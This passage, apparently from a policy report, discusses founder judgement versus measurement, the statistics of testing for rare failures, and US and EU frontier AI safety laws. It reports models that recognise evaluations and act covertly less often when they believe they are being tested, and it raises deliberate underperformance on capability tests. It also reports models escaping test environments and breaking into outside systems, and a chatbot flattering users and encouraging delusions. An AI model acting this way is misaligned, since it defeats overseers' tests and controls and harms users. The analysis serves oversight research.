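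Nobody can observe that 11% directly. Fitzgerald estimated the equivalent by studying more than 200 founders of listed US companies who died or became too ill to continue, because death and illness have little to do with a company's prospects. The study compared each company with one of similar size in the same industry that kept its founder. After the change, the companies' own innovation fell by about 10%, although they spent about as much on research as before. The new chief executives were 50% more likely to buy other companies, often for their technology, and investors thought better of those purchases than of the founders' deals. The two groups of companies didn't differ significantly in value. The loss of innovation is probably the most relevant result for an AI laboratory, though few of these companies resembled one.

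Selection can also make founders look better than they are, because investors often replace founders when a company is already in trouble. In Ewens and Marx's *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse in a simple comparison. To separate the effect of replacement from that of existing trouble, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from joining a competitor. These changes affected how many outside executives were available, regardless of any one start-up's condition. Using them, Ewens and Marx found that replacing the founder improved performance. The result applies to founders whom investors were considering replacing, so it doesn't mean that every start-up should replace its founder.

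A founder's value may also decline over time. *How Long Should a Founder Remain CEO?* (2021) reports that, across more than 2,000 listed companies, the founders' advantage disappeared three years after listing, then turned into a disadvantage. Honjo and Ikeda (2026), in *Founder-CEO Presence and Post-IPO Outcomes*, studied young companies on Japan's smaller stock markets. Sales and staff grew faster at companies whose founders stayed in charge after listing, but profitability and market value did not grow significantly faster.

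### How well founders manage

Share prices don't show how a founder runs the company day to day. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) used a survey of manufacturers in 32 countries, with 13,436 observations. Interviewers asked plant managers open questions and scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, without telling the managers about the scores. The practices covered monitoring, targets, and how companies promote and reward people.

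Companies owned and run by their founders scored 2.52 on average, compared with 2.95 for the rest. Differences such as size, industry and staff education explained about two thirds of the gap within each country. The founder-run companies were also 9.4% less productive after similar adjustments. Scores rose when a company passed from its founder to another kind of owner or manager, and rose most when the founder kept the largest stake but gave the top job to an outsider.

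The survey gives higher scores to managers who track performance and act on it, so a founder who relies on instinct will score badly almost by definition. The lower productivity of founder-run companies is stronger evidence of a problem, though management scores accounted for only about 13% of the gap. Managers at founder-run companies also tended to overestimate how well managed their companies were.

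None of these studies measures harm to anyone outside the company. A founder could earn investors 8% a year more than expected and still be a poor judge of whether a model is safe, because the share price may not react to a risk until something goes wrong.

### What experiments add

Studies of testing in start-ups are more consistent than studies of founders, and mostly favourable. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) tracked technology start-ups as some of them began to use A/B tests. The performance of the few that did improved by 30% to 100% after a year. An earlier version, *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (2019), found that with A/B testing, younger start-ups failed faster and older ones were more likely to grow large. The start-ups chose when to start testing, though, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes they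 made at the same time.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 759 firms in four trials, three in Italy and one in London. Everyone took a business course that covered interviews, surveys and experiments. Instructors also pressed half the firms to explain why their idea should work, derive predictions from the explanation and test them. One entrepreneur who sold electronics thought customers cared about solving a problem, not technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than those he advertised in the usual way.

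The extra training made firms 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and they did so about 2.7 weeks sooner. It also made them more likely to change direction radically once, and less likely to do so more than twice. Their revenue was about €7,000 higher on average, in a sample that averaged about €15,800. That figure is less reliable than the others because many firms had no revenue, while one took in almost €1.5 million.

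Both groups learned how to run experiments, so the gain seems to have come from deciding beforehand what the experiments should show. A founder can do this without giving up any authority. The high rate of abandonment is a benefit only if the abandoned ideas were bad. Camuffo and colleagues consider this likely but couldn't observe it.

Tests are useful partly because people are poor at predicting which ideas will work. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure the team cared about, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. The teams had presumably expected nearly all of them to help.

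But a successful test can also mislead. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, warn that people often misunderstand the statistics of these experiments. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help. Its tests detect 80% of the useful ideas and make a useless idea look good 2.5% of the time. The company will find 80 real improvements and about 22 false ones, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes do nothing.

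### The case for avoiding A/B tests

David Cramer, whose company Sentry makes software for finding programming errors, mostly avoids A/B tests. In passages from his essay *Optimizing for Taste*, quoted by Nielsen (2023) in a post of the same name, he argues that testing "fosters a culture of decision paralysis", in which nobody has to hold an opinion, and that it favours quick money over a good product. He also thinks people define data too narrowly, because a team that answers support requests and talks to customers every day has plenty of information, even if none of it comes from an experiment.

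Cramer's approach makes most sense for companies with few customers. A company needs about 30,000 people in each test group to reliably detect a rise in its visitor sign-up rate from 5% to 5.5%. A business with 2,000 customers can't run that test, so it has to decide another way. Willison quotes the programmer Malte Ubl, who thinks A/B tests work well mainly for gradual improvements to established consumer products. ChatGPT is such a product, which helps explain why OpenAI trusted its A/B test of the flattering update.

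Cramer closes by advising readers to make a decision because "You can always make a new one later," a line Willison singles out in a post also called *Optimizing for Taste*. This holds for a page layout, but Cramer's argument doesn't extend to safety decisions such as publishing a model that can help someone make a weapon, because a later decision can't undo the release.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

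The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman held opposite views of expertise and tried to settle when intuition works. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed on most of the important points. They accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in a situation reminds an expert of a pattern stored in memory.

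Expert judgement can become skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases, identified the signs they were using and taught those signs to new nurses.

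Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Experienced experts did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers, because events are too complicated to predict so far ahead. Firefighters would fail the second condition if they entered a skyscraper with a kind of structural damage they had never seen.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and his predictions kept coming true.

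Confidence is a poor guide to skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it's flimsy. Kahneman and Klein recommend ignoring confidence and asking how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it. They add that many of the business leaders celebrated in books for following their gut owe their success more to luck than to genius.

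Expertise is also uneven within a single profession. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. This supports Ben Kuhn's view that taste is narrow.

### Product design, research and catastrophe

Product design meets the two conditions fairly well. People who shape a chatbot's tone try many versions and learn within days how users react. They can become very good at noticing when an answer sounds wrong. But they rarely find out what happened to a user three months later, so they have little chance to develop an intuition for harms that appear slowly. If they judge their work by users' approval, they may even come to see flattery as good design.

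In research, how far judgement can be trusted depends on the size of the decision. A researcher may run hundreds of small experiments a year and see most results within days, which is enough practice to become skilled at choosing the next one. Large bets on a research direction give much less practice, because each takes years and a founder may make only five or six in a career.

Founders can also cause the outcomes they predict, as the doctor did by examining patients. Suppose a founder distrusts a research idea and gives it two people and very little computing power, while a favourite project gets 100 people. The first project fails and the second produces something, so the founder concludes that the doubts were justified. Giving the unpopular idea a fair trial now and then would use some computing time, but it's the only way to find out whether they were.

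Rare catastrophes meet neither condition. No founder has lived through dozens of AI disasters and learned to recognise what came before them. The 16 employees whom Anthropic surveyed about automating AI research were in a similar position, since no model had yet done what they were asked to predict.

Some specialists still have relevant skill. A virologist who has watched many students fail at a laboratory step can probably judge whether a model's answer would get them past it, but has no comparable experience of how many people would try to misuse that answer or how likely they are to succeed. Specialists also learn from near misses. When OpenAI's models twice escaped their test environments in 2026, its security staff learned how their barriers fail.

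Companies can sometimes improve on good judgement by writing it down. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician used those results, then tried it on new patients. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it removed the clinician's day-to-day inconsistency in judging similar cases. An AI company could likewise ask its testers which features of an answer bother them, then check the answers from every new version of its model for those features.

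### The rule of three

Measurement has its own difficulty with rare events, because a test can easily miss them. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that none of *n* independent conversations contains one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures in *n* conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which that chance is less than 5%.

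Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the limit. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 500 conversations without a dangerous answer, a tester can rule out only failure rates above 3/500, or 0.6%. If people then have 1.2 billion conversations with the chatbot, a rate just under that limit would produce almost 7.2 million dangerous answers. The test can't distinguish that outcome from one with no dangerous answers at all.

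| Clean conversations in the test | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures among 1.2 billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 7.2 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 12,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 120 |

A single failure weakens the result considerably. If one conversation in 500 produces a dangerous answer, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.95%, so it is misleading for a tester to dismiss the failure as a fluke and report a clean test.

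Companies can automate tests to reach the larger numbers, but then a program usually has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Asking the same question in 500 slightly different ways provides much less evidence than 500 unrelated conversations. A user trying to get a dangerous answer will search for the one wording that works, which a random sample would almost never include.

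The same rule limits what a founder can learn from a good record. Suppose a founder has launched 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. Even if every launch carried the same risk, that record would rule out only a risk above about 10% per launch. Newer models are more capable, so earlier launches give even less reassurance about the next one.

### How measures go wrong

A large sample doesn't help if the company is measuring the wrong thing, or if the measure stops working once people aim for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this second problem arises:

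- **Selecting for luck (regressional).** Imagine 20 equally good versions of a model whose test scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest scorer will look almost two points better than it is. A company that makes many versions and launches the winner should expect some disappointment.
- **Going beyond the normal range (extremal).** Among ordinary answers, those with more thumbs-up ratings may well be more helpful. Training can push a model far outside that range, to answers that people like because they flatter.
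- **Mistaking a sign for a cause (causal).** People return to a useful product, so daily visits can be a sign of usefulness. Sending users more notifications raises visits without making the product any more useful.
- **Gaming (adversarial).** A team with a launch date can train a model on problems very similar to those in a safety test. The score improves, and the model may be no safer.

A company can reduce the first problem by retesting the winning version on new questions, and the last by keeping the test away from the people who train the model.

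Tests also miss harms that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's launch checks missed flattery. People who use a model freely can notice these harms, which is the best argument for keeping hands-on testing even at a company with excellent measurements.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. This is becoming less safe to assume, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may now be better at this too.

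Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that they acted covertly less often when they believed this than when they didn't. The researchers couldn't rule out that better recognition of tests caused part of the improvement.

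If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a million clean trials would show little about how it behaves in use. Testers can make their tests more realistic, as OpenAI does when it replays records of earlier coding work, and companies can monitor models after release. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

### Matching the method to the decision

How much to rely on judgement rather than measurement depends mainly on how often people have faced a similar decision and how soon they learned whether they were right.

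| Decision | What people can learn from | Better guide |
|---|---|---|
| A small change to a popular product | Thousands of users within days | A/B tests |
| A chatbot's tone | Many versions and quick reactions, though slow harms stay hidden | Experienced testers, plus tests for known faults |
| Which research to pursue | Many small experiments but few large bets | Researchers' judgement, with predictions written down first |
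| A fairly common, visible harm | Enough trials to estimate a rate | Tests with a limit set beforehand |
| A rare catastrophe | Almost no past cases | Tests of dangerous abilities, strong safeguards, and specialists who can stop a release |

For a rare catastrophe, neither judgement nor measurement is good enough alone, so it makes sense to let either one stop a release. Suppose tests catch 70% of dangerous models and specialists independently catch 50%. Together they would catch 85%, because the specialists find half of the 30% that the tests miss. This rule also produces more false alarms. If the tests stop 10% of safe models and the specialists independently stop 20%, the company will hold back 28% of its safe models.

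That would be an absurd burden for a new button in an app, but a reasonable one for a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. The benefit shrinks if the specialists mostly read the test results before deciding, because they will tend to miss the same models that the tests miss. A company can avoid this by asking them for a written judgement before showing them the scores.

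## What laws and outside reviewers can check

A founder who controls a company can usually overrule or replace staff who object to a release, but can't replace an attorney general. How much outsiders can limit the founder depends on which of three things they can check: whether the company published a procedure for judging dangerous models, whether it followed that procedure, and whether its decision was sound.

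Anyone can do the first check online. The second requires access to internal records, and the third also requires enough expertise to disagree with people who know the model better. A company can pass the first two checks and still make a terrible decision by following a bad procedure.

### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

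*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each large company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and how the company reviews these before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

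The fourth set of rules is the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign have to show this some other way. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

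| Rules | Who must answer | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The company, with three named contacts | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company, with three named contacts | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2027 for disclosure and whistleblower rules, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
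| EU code | A board committee and named executives | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The dates for California and Illinois come from two summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, one from 2025 and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU penalty is in the European Commission's *Article 101*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

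None of the state laws fines the founder personally. New York requires a list of owners, but a publicly traded company has to name only those who hold at least 50%. Zuckerberg controls Meta with a much smaller stake, so he might not appear on the list.

The EU code is more specific about how companies should divide responsibility. A company automatically satisfies the code's rules on responsibility if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for core business such as research or product development. Anthropic's chief science officer is also its Responsible Scaling Officer, so the company probably wouldn't satisfy the rules automatically, though the code lets a company justify a different structure.

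### Which question each law reaches

| Rules | Did the company publish a procedure? | Did it follow the procedure? | Was the decision sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Only if the attorney general learns of a breach | No |
| New York | Yes, and "in detail" | Only if the attorney general learns of a breach | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes, through a yearly audit | No |
| EU code | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, if the AI Office investigates | Partly |

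A company that breaks its own framework can be fined in all three states. But California and New York don't send inspectors, so the attorney general has to hear of a breach from an employee, an incident report or the press. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

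New York also dropped its strongest rule. The original bill, as summarized by MultiState, would have banned a company from releasing a model that the company determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied directly to the release decision, although a confident founder could have avoided it by determining that the risk was reasonable. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the bill into line with California's law.

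Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any important deviation from the rules. The report must also assess whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry out its framework, which might reveal that the founder routinely ignores a safety officer. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

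The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the audit covers compliance, not whether the model was safe enough to release. By contrast, METR examined the reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Report, but Anthropic could veto publication of the review. No American law yet requires that a review examine the release decision and be published even if the company objects.

The EU code comes closest. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, using criteria that include a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies set their own level of acceptable risk but must fix the criteria before deciding on deployment. The code requires a finished framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. This makes it harder to choose a standard after seeing the results, though a company may already know roughly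 how its model performs by then.

The Commission can also test the company's answer. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers that include getting access to a model to evaluate it and requiring the company to reduce its risks, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. An official could conclude that a founder's decision was wrong and order a change. This depends on having officials who can judge a frontier model. When they finished the safety chapter in 2025, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and pay technical experts far more than usual.

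### A release against staff advice

Suppose a company's framework says that its leaders "will consider" the safety team's advice and "may" delay a release if the risk seems too high. A new model raises beginners' success at a difficult laboratory task by 27 percentage points. The safety team asks in writing for a six-week delay. The chief executive reads the request, disagrees and releases the model that afternoon along with an honest summary of the test.

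In California, it seems lawful for a founder to release a model against his safety team's advice if he considered the advice and the company's framework didn't require him to take it. The law requires the company to summarize its risk assessments but doesn't mention staff recommendations. He would be in trouble if the company wrote that its safety team had approved the release, since the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban excludes statements, including optimistic ones, that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

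In New York, the attorney general could argue that such a framework doesn't describe the process "in detail". The company might then pay a fine for a poor document, but the release would stand. An Illinois auditor could criticize the weak controls, perhaps a year later. Under the EU code, the company would need to set a measurable limit for a risk like this one. A limit of 20 points would require it to add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead, but it might have set the limit at 40, which would not trigger those steps.

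Suppose the company promises in its framework not to release any model that raises beginners' success by more than 20 points unless its head of biosecurity agrees in writing. The head of biosecurity refuses to approve such a model, and the chief executive releases it anyway. This clearly breaks the company's framework, which is a violation in every state where the law is in force. If the company then says it followed its framework, that is probably a second violation.

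The precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than the vague one, even though the model, the test result and the decision are the same. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to write "may consider". Stelling and colleagues had already found this kind of phrase in most frameworks before any of these state laws took effect. New York requires detail and the EU requires measurable limits, which should encourage more precise promises, but nobody knows yet how strictly officials will apply these requirements.

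A founder can also avoid the limits in a precise framework by changing it. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but he could apparently remove the 20-point limit on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. Outsiders would at least see that he had changed the rule and could compare the dates.

A company can also reduce its legal risk by keeping the document that satisfies the law separate from its other promises. OpenAI, for example, has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators as well as its *Preparedness Framework*. It is unclear whether a court would treat a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* as a breach of the *Frontier Governance Framework*. An attorney general could still argue that the company had made misleading statements about how it manages risk.

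### How much a fine of $1 million matters

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies its $1 million first fine only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company just above that threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours, and one with revenue of $20 billion does so in 26 minutes.

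Delaying a release can cost much more than the fines for breaking the framework. If the model in the example would bring in $2 million a day, waiting six weeks would cost $84 million, while first fines in all three states would total $3 million. A founder who cared only about money would pay the fines. Small penalties can add up when there are many violations, as they did for Meta in New Mexico, where a jury counted 75,000, but a single release would involve far fewer.

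The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect the decision. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum of 3% is $600 million, about seven times the cost of the delay. The actual fine could be lower, and the Commission can impose one only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

In the United States, a state lawsuit may matter more to a company than the fine itself. It could force the company to hand over internal messages, damage its reputation with business customers and give its directors a reason to question the chief executive. Those effects are hard to estimate because the oldest of these laws is less than a year old.

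### What counts as an incident

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. A company has to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any case where a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

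OpenAI's escapes in 2026 show how much this leaves to a company's judgment. In July, models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and in September an agent reached an outside chatbot. There are no reports that either escape injured anyone. OpenAI probably had to report them in California only if the models' tricks counted as deception and raised the risk of a catastrophe enough, which its own staff would be the first to judge. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was hurt, so the July break-in fits its wording more easily.

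Companies must also send the states summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. An official could learn from such a summary about a dangerous model that the public has never heard of. The reports stay confidential, and the public gets only combined, anonymous information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

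The state laws don't cover most of the harm that staff warned about in the earlier disputes, because a chatbot that flatters troubled people, a romantic companion for teenagers and an image editor that undresses people in photographs don't threaten 50 lives in a single incident. The EU code does cover serious harm to a person's mental health, which a company must report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

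### Protection for staff who speak up

Outsiders often depend on employees to tell them that something went wrong. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to silence them by contract. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists.

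An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report. This helps employees because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report does not see it. A complaint about a founder therefore goes to the other directors but not to the founder.

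These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The designers who felt uneasy about the flattering version of ChatGPT probably wouldn't have qualified, although California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations. Vague frameworks also make protection harder to claim. In the first version of the example, the company broke no rule, so a safety team member would have to base the claim on the danger itself.

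Illinois has similar rules, but New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU code mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. The experts who led its drafting thought existing legal protection was too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel for AI workers.

### Investigations after the fact

Consumer protection law covers many of the harms that the new laws leave out. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. The agency had begun investigating that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and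 sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. To show deception, it compares what a company told people with what it did, so a broken promise is stronger evidence than a vague statement. A practice can be unfair even without a promise if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Applying this test comes close to judging whether a company's decision was sound. However, a subpoena only demands evidence, and the FTC hasn't announced any finding against either company.

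Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided the cases yet.

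Lawsuits can reveal who made a decision, which a published framework rarely does. The message about a "Mark decision" at Meta became public only because New Mexico had sued. But a court acts after people have been hurt, often years later. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, makes this objection in *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026). He points out that governments require banks to hold enough money and power plants to have safety procedures, and don't "just rely on a lawsuit after a nuclear meltdown".

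### What companies object to and what they propose

AI companies have a reasonable case against writing detailed tests into law. Anthropic's tests changed too fast for its own board to approve them in advance, and legislatures are slower than boards. A test written into law in 2026 might be saturated by 2027. Officials also know less about a new model than the people who built it. Laws that require a good procedure but let the company choose the tests avoid these problems, but they leave the founder's judgement largely unchecked.

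Another objection concerns cost and uncertainty. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws. The patchwork objection is weaker for these three laws because their definitions and main duties are nearly the same. A company that writes a detailed framework and reports incidents within 72 hours would meet most of the requirements in all three states.

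AI companies themselves want outsiders to solve the problem of competition. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

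One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. An outsider with access to the model could check the figure, which is an advantage over staff surveys. But perplexity measures general ability and depends on the text used, so a limit based on it wouldn't show whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon. The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

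A voluntary accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on 29 September has a similar gap. It includes outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, but Vellante notes that it creates no penalties and no public authority with a right of access. If an assessor concludes that a model isn't safe, the founder can still decide what to do.

### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

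Congress has considered overriding state AI laws at least twice in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had questioned Altman about OpenAI's safety board, published a draft bill that would override those laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

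A September Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give the federal government more power than any state has now. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care). The government could also block an unsafe model. Of the four kinds of American law discussed here, this would be the first to let an official overrule a founder before release, although its effect would depend on who had to prove that the model was unsafe.

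The midterm elections have changed who will negotiate. Writing in December in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doesn't expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a company that expects Congress to act soon has less reason to build its release process around the state rules. A federal law that overrode those rules without replacing the audits would remove the Illinois requirement before the first auditor started work.
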